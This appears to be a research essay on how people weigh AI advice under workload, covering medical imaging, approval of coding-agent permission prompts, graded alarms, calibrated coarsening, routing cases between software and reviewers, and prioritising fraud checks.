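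High load can coincide with less accurate reading. In *AI-assisted radiologists vs. standard double reading for rib fracture detection*, radiologists working without AI were least accurate in the early morning, when they had the most fractures to find, and their accuracy also declined through the afternoon. The AI alone was equally accurate at all hours. It could therefore be sensible for radiologists to follow such an AI more often at busy times.

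Reading times show how people divide their attention. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists took a median of 16 seconds over scans that the AI had tagged as normal, 30 seconds over those it had left unclassified, and 99 seconds over those where it flagged a reading of normal as doubtful. This fits the models of costly attention, in which reviewers should spend less time on scans with a lower probability of cancer. But none of these imaging studies varied the consequences of mistakes, and the mammography figures aren't separated into busy and quiet hours.

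### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

AI coding agents write software and run commands, and many need a developer's permission before they act. The developer has to weigh how likely the action is to be harmless against the damage it could do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Neither post gives the number of prompts or the period covered, so the difference may not be a real increase.

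A high approval rate also doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 requests, of which 1,900 (95%) are harmless. Approving a harmful request causes a loss of 100, and refusing a harmless one causes a loss of 20.

| Reviewer | Harmless requests approved | Harmful requests approved | Approval rate | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every request correctly | 1,900 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
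| Refuses one request in 20 at random | 1,805 | 95 | 95% | 11,400 |
| Approves everything | 1,900 | 100 | 100% | 10,000 |

The first two reviewers have the same approval rate, although one makes no mistakes and the other catches only 5% of the harmful requests. The second reviewer loses more than the one who approves everything. To tell the first two apart, a company has to know which requests were harmful.

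Anthropic supplied that information in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command in place of a normal prompt. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The low refusal rate is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% figure, because anyone who read and understood the command had good reason to refuse it.

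The decline could be due to fatigue, but people also learn from 50 harmless prompts that the next one is probably harmless, so reading it seems less worthwhile. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer normally would. The experiment did not vary the size of the possible damage, and it varied load only through the number of earlier prompts.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes. Users may reject plans more often than prompts because they read plans more carefully, or because plans more often need changes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, similarly warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

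Surveys of how closely people review actions rely on self-reports. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 130 (64%) said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share who said this was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected tools (36%), which suggests that developers give some weight to the possible damage. But the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types without close review more often than the others did.

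Developers may also be unable to see what is at stake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage to files by AI agents. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Prompts typically show a command and not its effect on the files, so even an attentive developer may not know the cost of a mistake. (These are all cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval leads to damage.)

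### What a workplace log should record

To estimate the weights that reviewers give to probability and payoff, an organisation would need to log at least six things for each decision.

| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed probability | The figure or label on the screen, and whether the same alert had appeared before | People may follow fewer alerts because the alerts are weaker |
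| Error costs | The likely loss from each kind of mistake in this case | Without variation in costs, a low weight on payoff looks like a default shift |
| Time spent | Seconds on the case, and any further evidence opened | A decision after a cross-check no longer depends on the displayed probability in the same way |
| Workload | Queue length, other alerts on the screen and hours since the shift began | Yearly totals can't identify busy moments |
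| Decision | What the reviewer did, as well as which button they pressed | An override may still follow part of the advice |
| Later outcome | Whether the recommendation was right, including when the reviewer rejected it | Approval and override rates alone can't identify mistakes |

The decision field is hard to fill in accurately. In Paterno's thesis, clinicians gave 1,088 reasons for overriding alerts while keeping both drugs, and 748 of these were promises to monitor the patient or adjust the dose "as recommended". Many overrides may therefore have partly followed the advice. But some clinicians chose the dose-adjustment reason for a drug pair whose alert recommended no dose, so the stated reasons are not reliable either.

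Records often lack outcomes for one kind of decision. A bank usually hears about a fraudulent payment it released, but may never learn whether a payment it blocked was honest unless the customer complains. Investigating a random sample of both kinds of decision would avoid the resulting bias. Few organisations may be ready to do this with AI agents, since only 41 of the 203 developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

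With these fields, analysts could fit the two-weight model to each reviewer's decisions and let the default and both weights change with workload. Busy hours might still bring harder cases, but unplanned staff absences could help separate the effects of workload and case difficulty, because they lengthen the queue for the remaining reviewers without changing the kind of case that arrives.

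## Tests of displays that present probability and cost

A reviewer who sees only a fraud flag has to estimate the probability that it is right, recall what each mistake would cost, and compare the probability with the threshold. A display that presents the probability and costs can reduce this work. That should help most when cognitive load is high, but few researchers have tested the same display with and without load.

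### Estimating the probability

A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, has at least one level between silence and a full alarm, such as amber for a possible fault and red for a probable one. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, tested one in the simulated chemical plant described earlier. Sixty people did the container and ordering tasks at the same time. Half had a plain red alarm, and half had a graded alarm that split the same alerts into amber and red. Half of each group could also cross-check containers.

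| | Plain alarm | Graded alarm, amber | Graded alarm, red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per 100 containers | 68 | 52 | 16 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 44% at most | 31% at most | 88% |
| Followed when no check was available | 67% | 31% | 99% |
| Followed unchecked when a check was available | 1% | 1% | 63% |
| Checked when a check was available | 92% | 92% | 37% |

Each kind of mistake lost 2 points, so the threshold was one half. Without a check, the best response was to follow red alerts from the graded alarm and ignore its amber alerts and every alert from the plain alarm. People with the graded alarm came much closer to the best response. About 30 containers in every 100 were faulty, so the rates in the table imply roughly 25 wrong decisions per 100 containers with the graded alarm and 36 with the plain one. Someone who ignored every alert from the plain alarm would have made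 only 30.

When people could check, the two groups made equally few wrong decisions, but the group with the graded alarm checked about 54 of the 68 alerts, compared with about 63 for the group with the plain alarm. The graded alarm also led to more correct orders, whether or not people could check.

All participants did two tasks at once, so the experiment tested them under load, but it had no low-load group for comparison. Wiczorek and Manzey describe two earlier experiments on the effect of workload. Sorkin and colleagues (1988) found a benefit from graded alarms only when workload was high, but they tested just four people. Bustamante (2008) found a benefit when workload was low as well. Researchers also cite Clark and Bustamante's *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays* as evidence that graded alarms are particularly useful under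 high workload or when the event is rare.

The benefit disappeared in a later test. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, 2015) reports two studies in which people did several tasks at once and could cross-check the alarms. Changing the mix of alert types made no difference to performance. When checking cost more, the graded alarm was no better than a plain one. This is surprising, because a higher cost should make it more useful to avoid needless checks. My guess is that people kept checking the weaker alerts regardless, as students did when checks took longer in the earlier plant experiments.

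A display can also present the probability as a count. In a frequency format, the fraud reviewer would see that 90 of 1,089 flags were right, rather than that the AI catches 90% of frauds. An icon array would show the same count as coloured figures among grey ones. Either should make it harder to mistake the hit rate for the predictive value, because the count already reflects the base rate, but neither helps the reviewer weigh the costs. In some of the plant experiments, students saw the numbers of right and wrong alerts before they began both tasks, but no group saw percentages instead. Those experiments therefore did not test whether counts are easier than percentages for a busy person, although that is a reasonable expectation.

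People often make poor use of percentages, even though a percentage is more exact than an amber light. The radiologists described earlier became no more accurate on average when they saw an AI's probabilities. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, found a similar result among 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience, who decided whether to approve real loan applications and earned $0.10 for each correct decision. The specialists were right 68% of the time with the application alone and 70% when they also saw an AI's estimate of the chance of repayment, which was not a significant improvement. They would have been right 82% of the time if they had approved loans whenever that estimate was above 50% and rejected the rest. Neither the radiologists nor the loan specialists had a time limit or a second task, so these results describe confidence displays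 without added load.

### Comparing the probability with the threshold

Calibrated coarsening removes the need for reviewers to weigh the AI's score against the costs of mistakes. The software divides the scores into a few categories, usually two, at a cutoff calculated from those costs, and shows the reviewer only the category each case falls in.

The position of the cut matters a great deal. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of flags with fraud probabilities of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.10, and its reviewers block the payments above the cut and release the rest. A missed fraud costs the usual 100 and a needless block costs the usual 20.

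| Probability that the flag is right | Expected loss with a cut at 1/6 | Expected loss with a cut at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 (block) | 2 (block) |
| 0.30 | 14 (block) | 30 (release) |
| 0.10 | 10 (release) | 10 (release) |
| Average | 8.7 | 14 |

With the cut at 1/2, the 0.30 and 0.10 flags have the same label, so even a reviewer who remembers the costs can't treat them differently. That reviewer's best option is to block everything, for an average loss of 11.3. With the cut at 1/6, following the label gives the same result as calculating correctly from the exact figures.

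Coarsening can also correct a reviewer who disregards payoffs and blocks only payments that are more likely than not to be fraudulent. If this reviewer sees "30%", they release the payment. With a cut at 1/6, they learn only that the payment is in a group of which 60% are fraudulent, so they block it. Dreyfuss and Hoong describe the same mechanism for people who give the AI's score too little weight compared with their own judgment, where grouping a moderate score with stronger ones makes it more persuasive.

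This depends on the mix of flags. If 0.30 flags were more than twice as common as 0.90 flags, fewer than half the payments above the cut would be fraudulent. The reviewer who disregards payoffs would then release all of them, including those with 0.90 flags, which they would have blocked if they had seen that figure. Most fraud flags are weak, so a bank may do better to label the category "block" than to state its average probability.

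Coarsening discards information, so it would never help a reviewer who combined all the evidence perfectly. For everyone else, Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best single cut is approximately the score at which someone with only the AI's score would change their decision, which is 1/6 in the fraud example. The approximation is good if moving the cut slightly hardly changes who follows the label, and if the people who follow it have much the same evidence of their own as those who don't.

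The experiment tested three cutoffs. Each specialist decided on ten loan applications in each of five conditions, in random order. Specialists lost the same bonus for wrongly approving a loan as for wrongly denying one, so the best cutoff in theory was 50%.

| What the specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's exact estimate of repayment | 70% |
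| Whether the estimate was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 67% |

The cut at 50% closed about a third of the gap between the exact estimate and the best possible result. The gain was 4 percentage points, plus or minus about 3, and it falls to 2.9 points after adjusting for which applications people saw. Most of the improvement came from specialists approving creditworthy applicants they might otherwise have turned down. The improvement was also larger among people who gave too little weight to an AI's information in a separate test, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

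Specialists took about 43 seconds per application with the 50% cut, roughly 3 seconds less than with the exact estimate. This suggests that the label took less effort to use, but the experiment did not vary load. The design also favoured coarsening, because the AI had every detail that the specialists saw, which left them nothing useful to add. A fraud analyst who has just phoned the customer has information that the AI lacks, and would want to know whether the AI's estimate was 20% or 90%.

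Dreyfuss and Hoong report that coarsening brought no benefit over the full score in an online fact-checking experiment described in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). Participants there also gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgment. They were not specialists, and the coarsened display gave the average score in each category rather than a yes or no. Either difference, or the different task, could explain the conflicting results.

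An experiment in the chemical plant tested a similar idea under load, although its designers were studying how many levels an alarm should have. Students did the ordering task at the same time and had no way to check the alarms. Results were available for 59 of them, divided among four alarms:

- an ordinary plain alarm that was right 43% of the time
- a three-level alarm with warnings that were right 29% of the time and alarms that were right 88% of the time
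- a four-level alarm that split those warnings into weak ones, right 18% of the time, and strong ones, right 50% of the time
- a stricter plain alarm that stayed silent for the weak warnings and was right 69% of the time.

The stricter plain alarm gave the best results. It missed more faulty containers than the other alarms, but students who used it missed the fewest faults overall because they consistently followed it. Mistakes carried equal penalties, so the best threshold for treating a container as faulty was a probability of one half, and the designers had in effect set the alarm's cutoff close to that. The three-level alarm was not significantly better than the ordinary plain alarm, despite its advantage in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment. Ten of the 14 students with the four-level alarm ignored most of the weak warnings, and half followed nearly all the strong ones, so many were already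 treating the four levels as two.

None of the alarms led to more correct orders than the others, so there is no sign that the simpler display freed attention for other work. The experiment also had no group with a lighter workload, so it shows that a well-placed cut can help busy people, but not that it helps them more than it would help people with time to spare.

### Recalling the costs

Blocking payments when the probability of fraud exceeds 1/6 is right only when a missed fraud costs five times as much as a needless block. If a needless block costs €20, the threshold for a payment the size of the average fraudulent credit transfer in the euro area should be about 1.1%. Software can recalculate the threshold for each payment, or developers can build the costs into the AI.

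Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares these two approaches. To build the costs in, developers penalise the AI during training five times as heavily for errors on frauds as for errors on honest payments. If the true probability is q, the AI then learns to report

5q / (5q + (1 − q)).

| True probability of fraud | Score with the costs built in |
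|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.30 | 0.68 |
| 1/6 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.36 |

The reviewer now only has to block payments that score above one half. Someone who disregards payoffs under load would do this anyway, and would make the right decision on every flag in the table. But the score is no longer a probability, and a careful reviewer who mistakes it for one will count the costs twice. The 0.10 flag now scores 0.36, which is above their threshold of 1/6, so they will wrongly block the payment.

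In principle, building costs into an AI's training leads to the same decisions as applying them to its scores afterwards. But data and computing capacity limit training, and Gans argues that building costs in can reduce how much the AI learns. The weighted penalties can make some distinctions between cases less valuable during training, so the AI learns them less well and its scores move closer together. Nobody can recover those distinctions from the scores afterwards. Under the paper's assumptions, an AI trained without costs is therefore at least as useful for any decision, provided that people can apply the costs without effort. One of those assumptions can fail for some ways of scaling the penalties, so developers would have to check it for their own system.

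Cognitive load changes the comparison because reading an informative score takes attention. In Gans's model, people either ignore the tool or use attention to get information from it. Gans measures that information by the fall in entropy, as in the earlier theory of limited attention. Building the costs in is better when the attention saved is worth more than the information lost.

For example, in the earlier case, half the flags have a probability of 0.30 and half have 0.10. Exact probabilities reduce the average expected loss from 16 (for blocking everything) to 12. Suppose an AI with the costs built in learns less, so its scores are equivalent to probabilities of only 0.26 and 0.14. These scores reduce the loss to 14.4 but take about a third as much attention to use. The table shows how much each kind of score reduces the loss after subtracting the cost of attention.

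| Price of attention | Exact probabilities | Costs built in |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 120 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 150 | Not worth reading | Not worth reading |

At a price of 20, the exact probabilities are much better. Building in the costs is better only when the price is between about 114 and 140, and then only slightly. Other figures could widen that range, but the example shows that a heavy load alone does not justify building in the costs. The paper is purely theoretical, so the expected benefit for a reviewer under load still needs to be tested in an experiment.

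Gans also points out that designers can avoid the trade-off by training the AI without costs and then applying the costs in a simple display, such as risk categories or an explicit recommendation. Calibrated coarsening does this. The reviewer gets an easy-to-use label, and the bank keeps the exact probabilities and can move the cutoff when its costs change.

Either approach can hide the costs from the reviewer. Software that counts only the bank's own share of fraud losses, as in the earlier example, will recommend releasing a payment flagged at 0.30. A reviewer who sees only "release" cannot tell that the software left out the customer's share.

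The costs may also be wrong for a particular case. If the software assumes that every fraud costs €100, it will recommend releasing a €10,000 transfer with a 10% chance of being fraudulent, even though the expected loss is €1,000 from releasing it and €18 from blocking it. A reviewer with time might notice the amount and overrule the software. A reviewer who relies on the label because they are busy probably won't, so the display removes a safeguard when it saves the most effort.

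Reviewers may also have their own view of the costs. Dreyfuss and Hoong asked the loan specialists where they would set the cutoff, and many chose a point above 50%, although the experiment rewarded both kinds of correct decision equally. The researchers suggest that lenders learn to look for clearly good applicants. Such a specialist can't tell whether they disagree with the AI's prediction or with the lender's priorities unless they can see the costs behind the recommendation.

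Displaying the costs would address this, but the alarm and loan experiments did not test it. The closest workplace evidence comes from severity-graded drug alerts, which both showed severity and interrupted less often, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

One possible display would show the loss at which the decision changes. If a needless block costs €20, blocking a payment with a 0.30 flag is worthwhile when a missed fraud would cost more than about €47. With a 0.10 flag, the figure is €180. The reviewer would only have to compare that figure with the payment amount, and could still adjust for anything unusual, such as money the bank could recover. Researchers could test whether this helps under load by comparing the display with a plain "block" or "release", using payments of very different sizes, with and without a second task.

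## Tests of which cases reach the reviewer, and when

A better display can make each decision easier, but the reviewer still has to make all of them. A bank can also let software settle some payments alone, withhold some of the AI's advice, or change when the reviewer sees that advice. These designs could leave reviewers more attention for the cases that need it, but they can also work poorly if the bank tuned them to reviewers who weren't busy.

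### Sending a person only some cases

The August 2026 version of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* gives a rule for choosing which cases to automate. Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and suppose x is accurate on average, so that 80% of statements with an x of 0.8 are true. Let V(x) be the chance that a person classifies the statement correctly after seeing x. Software that decides alone picks the more likely answer, so its chance of being right is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If every correct answer is worth the same, the software should decide alone wherever that chance is higher than V(x), and a person should decide the rest.

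Someone who made full use of the AI's assessment would never score lower than the AI, because they could always copy it. The rule therefore improves accuracy only when people use the assessment badly, as the radiologists did.

The researchers estimated V(x) by paying 1,501 people to judge 30 factual statements each. People saw an assessment from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and could search the web. When x was 0.5, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. They did worse than the AI when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, so the rule sends people only the statements between those limits.

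The researchers then tested this rule and four other policies on new participants, who judged eight statements under each. The table leaves out the coarsened display described earlier. The times are averages over all statements, including those the software decided, which count as zero.

| Policy | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
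| People decide everything and see x | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| Software decides confident cases, people see x for the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Software decides confident cases, people decide the rest without seeing x | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Routing raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and cut human time by more than half, compared with showing people x for every statement. Software alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, so people still improved accuracy. For a busy reviewer, the time saved may matter more than the small gain in accuracy.

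The researchers also used their estimate of V(x) to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, the model alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best routing rule would send people 13.9% of statements and raise accuracy to only 86.7%. If people decided every statement with the model's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

The AI's probability varied between statements, but every correct answer earned the same bonus and the experiment did not vary load. When errors have unequal costs, checks are worth most when the probability is near the decision threshold rather than near 1/2, so a bank would have to compare expected losses instead of accuracy.

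### When load changes V(x)

Suppose a busy hour lowers people's accuracy by 5 percentage points on every statement the rule sends them. If V(x) is linear between the points given above, the range in which people beat the AI shrinks from 0.33–0.69 to about 0.40–0.61. A rule fitted in a quiet hour would still send people a statement with an x of 0.65. They would be right about 62% of the time, compared with 65% for the AI, and these extra cases would lengthen the queue.

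Load could also change the shape of V(x). Hurried reviewers might copy the AI more often, which would raise their accuracy where the AI is confident and lower it where their own judgment used to help. A bank can't tell which change to expect without estimating V(x) in both busy and quiet periods.

Some routing software is designed to adjust during a session. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, point out that existing methods keep the same cutoffs however tired the person is. Their software counts the cases a person has handled and learns when to send fewer. In one of their example fatigue curves, accuracy starts at 80%, rises to 95% as the person warms up, then declines towards 50%. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, instead use the person's recent right and wrong answers, which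 avoids assuming a particular pattern of fatigue.

Both teams report that their methods are more accurate than routing that ignores such changes, but they tested them on simulated reviewers. Mou and colleagues based some of their simulations on records of real people labelling images. Both teams' methods also count every mistake equally, which could mislead a bank.

For example, Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Either a lower d′ or a lower cutoff could explain this. If a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm, a lower cutoff could be an improvement even though it produces more mistakes.

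Another difficulty is that the software can measure a reviewer's accuracy only on the cases it sends them. If it stops sending cases after a run of errors, it can't detect that the reviewer has recovered after a break, so it would have to keep sending an occasional case.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

A bank can have a person decide every case and still give them less AI advice to consider. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, answering each before and after the AI's response. The AI advised one group on every decision but gave the other group no advice on two decisions, chosen at random from the third to sixth. The researchers measured acceptance of the advice on the last two decisions, when everyone received it.

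| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted, high perceived expertise | 38% | 53% |
| Advice accepted, others | 73% | 68% |
| Felt burden (1–5), high perceived expertise | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Felt burden (1–5), others | 2.8 | 2.8 |

"High perceived expertise" means the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest. The effects on acceptance and burden differed significantly between this group and the others, although the others' drop in acceptance could be due to chance. How well people actually did on their first answers did not explain the difference.

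Among self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in receptiveness rather than increased it. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. For those whose AI abstained, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. The decline in the first group resembles the falling response to repeated alerts in hospitals, but here the advice was always sound.

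The paper attributes the experts' higher acceptance to their lighter burden, but it estimates that the lighter burden accounts for only 2.3 of the 15 percentage points of difference. People also rated their burden only once, after all the decisions. Another possible reason for the difference is that the AI that always advised sometimes told people to swap one good option for another equally good one. Self-rated experts may have tired of this pointless advice, although the researchers found no sign that more disagreement with the AI led to lower acceptance.

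The experiment did not vary the quality of the advice or the payoff, and it added no other task. Abstention was also random, so people could learn nothing about the decision from it. A fraud-detection AI would be more likely to abstain when its confidence was low, and its screen would need to distinguish "no advice" from "this payment looks honest". A hurried analyst who confused the two would release some of the payments that most needed a check.

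### Advice before or after a first answer

The timing of advice can matter as much as its amount. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop and colleagues had people use a set of rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time, so someone who always followed it would average 0.7.

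Their second experiment gave 316 people 20 minutes each to solve puzzles. Half saw timers, including one for a recommended maximum of 60 seconds per puzzle. Some people got advice with the puzzle, some got it after giving a first answer, some got none, and the rest got a random mix of the three. In the table, "poor advice followed" is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people accepted.

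| Advice | Score, no timers | Seconds per puzzle | Poor advice followed | Score, timers | Seconds per puzzle | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86 | — | 51% | 44 | — |
| With the puzzle | 77% | 76 | 41% | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| After a first answer | 79% | 79 | 36% | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| Random mix | 73% | 76 | 50% | 73% | 54 | 44% |

Without timers, the three ways of giving advice did not differ significantly. With timers, people who saw the advice at once were faster but followed more of the poor advice, and their scores were similar to those of the other groups given advice.

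At those speeds, people would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes with immediate advice and 17 with advice after a first answer. Immediate advice is better for a queue in which unanswered cases earn nothing and mistakes carry no further penalty. It also leads to more mistakes, because people get through more puzzles. If the small difference in scores is real, answering first becomes better once the penalty for each point lost is more than about twice the value of a point gained. The experiment did not test such penalties.

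Swaroop and colleagues also looked for a rule to decide when to show advice to each person on each puzzle. On hard puzzles under time pressure, people prone to following poor advice scored 55% when they saw advice immediately and 70% when they saw it after giving a first answer. The others did about equally well either way and were faster with immediate advice. This suggests delaying advice only for people prone to following poor advice, and only on hard cases. But this was an exploratory analysis of existing data, and the researchers did not test the rule on new people.

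In their first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. After working with timers, they stayed fast in the blocks without them. So a quiet hour after a busy one may be a poor measure of how a bank's reviewers behave without load.

### The earlier idea of forcing people to think

Asking for an answer before showing advice is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision to make people think. Doctors and pilots used such steps, including checklists, before researchers applied them to AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. People either answered before seeing the AI's advice, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button if they wanted to see it.

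When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time with the forcing designs and 64% of the time when they saw its advice and explanation at once. With forcing, they found the right ingredient on these meals 27% of the time instead of 8%, but people without any AI found it 49% of the time. Across all the meals, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the gain on those should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 percentage points. People probably lost most of that gain by rejecting some of the AI's correct advice.

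The benefit also depended on whether people enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share who got the whole task right rose from 2% to 11% among people who do, and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a later experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The designs again did least for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

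Cognitive forcing assumes that people have spare capacity and need a reason to use it, but a person under load may have no spare capacity. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add to cognitive load and worsen performance. The alien puzzles suggest that answering first can still protect people from poor advice under time pressure, but it added 14 seconds per puzzle. In a queue of 60 payments an hour, a 30-second wait before each one would take up half the hour.

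### A second person only when needed

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reviewers not see the AI's advice. A person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides.

The researchers tested this by combining people's recorded judgements from ten existing datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. On average, the method was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice. The AI was right on 77% of cases, but people who disagreed with it tended to keep their own answer, switching only 34% of the time when the AI was right. An independent second person chose the AI's answer in 71% of those cases. But the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with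 80% for people who saw the advice.

The method needs more labour. The person and the AI disagreed on about 33% of cases, so each case took an average of 1.33 human judgements instead of one. At that rate, staff who could make only 60 judgements would finish about 45 cases instead of 60. A fairer comparison would give the people who saw the advice the same extra labour, such as a second opinion on a third of their cases.

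Load could make the method less accurate and increase how often it needs a second person. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, each person is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The method is then right 82.6% of the time and needs a second person for 38% of cases. If load lowers each person's accuracy to 60%, the method is right only 74.4% of the time, worse than the AI alone, and needs a second person for 44% of cases. Berger and colleagues did not vary load, so these figures are only calculations from their formula.

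The method also treats both kinds of mistake alike. Given the costs in the fraud example, a bank might do better to block some disputed payments without asking anyone else.

### A queue with too little checking time

Suppose 60 payments arrive in an hour and an analyst has 30 minutes to check them. A missed fraud costs 100 and a needless block costs 20. A check always gives the right answer, but some checks take longer than others. The software applies the threshold of 1/6 to every payment the analyst doesn't check.

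| Payment | Number | Probability of fraud | Decision without a check | Expected loss without a check | Minutes to check | Loss removed per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong flag | 6 | 0.90 | Block | 2 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Medium flag | 8 | 0.30 | Block | 14 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Weak flag | 10 | 0.10 | Release | 10 | 2 | 5.0 |
| No flag | 36 | 0.01 | Release | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Without any checks, the expected loss is 260 for the hour. Checking every payment would take 142 minutes, so the analyst has to leave most of them to the software. Dividing the time equally would allow 30 seconds per payment, too little to complete any check. The next table compares four ways of choosing which payments to check.

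| Order of checking | Checks completed | Expected loss removed | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one, as payments arrive | About 13 | 55 | 205 |
| Highest probability of fraud first | 9 | 54 | 206 |
| Largest expected loss first | 8 | 108 | 152 |
| Most loss removed per minute first, with one random check | 13 | 129 | 131 |

Sorting the queue by the probability of fraud is no better than taking payments as they come, because the analyst spends 18 minutes confirming strong flags that the software would have blocked anyway. In the last method, the analyst checks all ten weak flags and two medium ones, then spends the last two minutes on a randomly chosen unflagged payment. This removes more than twice as much loss as one-by-one review in the same time.

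The software should do the sorting, since calculating these figures would take up much of the time the analyst saves. The example also assumes that the analyst stays accurate through a run of uncertain cases. If such a run is more tiring than a normal mix, a bank would have to account for the added fatigue in the ranking.

The random check removes only 1 from the expected loss, but the bank needs it to find out whether the AI's probabilities are still right. If fraudsters found a method that the AI misses, and the share of frauds among unflagged payments rose from 1% to 7%, checking one of these payments would remove 3.5 per minute, as much as checking a medium flag. An analyst who checked only flagged payments would never discover the increase. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* notes that designers can correct an AI's probabilities if they have the true answers for a sample of cases. The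 bank should choose that sample at random, because unflagged payments picked for looking suspicious would include more fraud than is typical of the group.

One analyst making one random check an hour would produce too few results to learn much from. If 20 analysts each made one an hour, the bank would have 100 results after five hours. About one would be a fraud if the AI's figure was right, and about seven if the share had risen to 7%. As with the workplace log described earlier, the random checks should also cover some blocked payments.

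If the bank ranked checks only by the loss removed per minute, it would drop these random checks first when time ran short. With only 15 minutes, the analyst would remove the most expected loss, 70, by checking seven weak flags. Replacing one of those checks with a random check of an unflagged payment would reduce the amount removed to 61. The bank therefore has to reserve time for random checks in advance and accept a slightly higher loss in its busiest hours.
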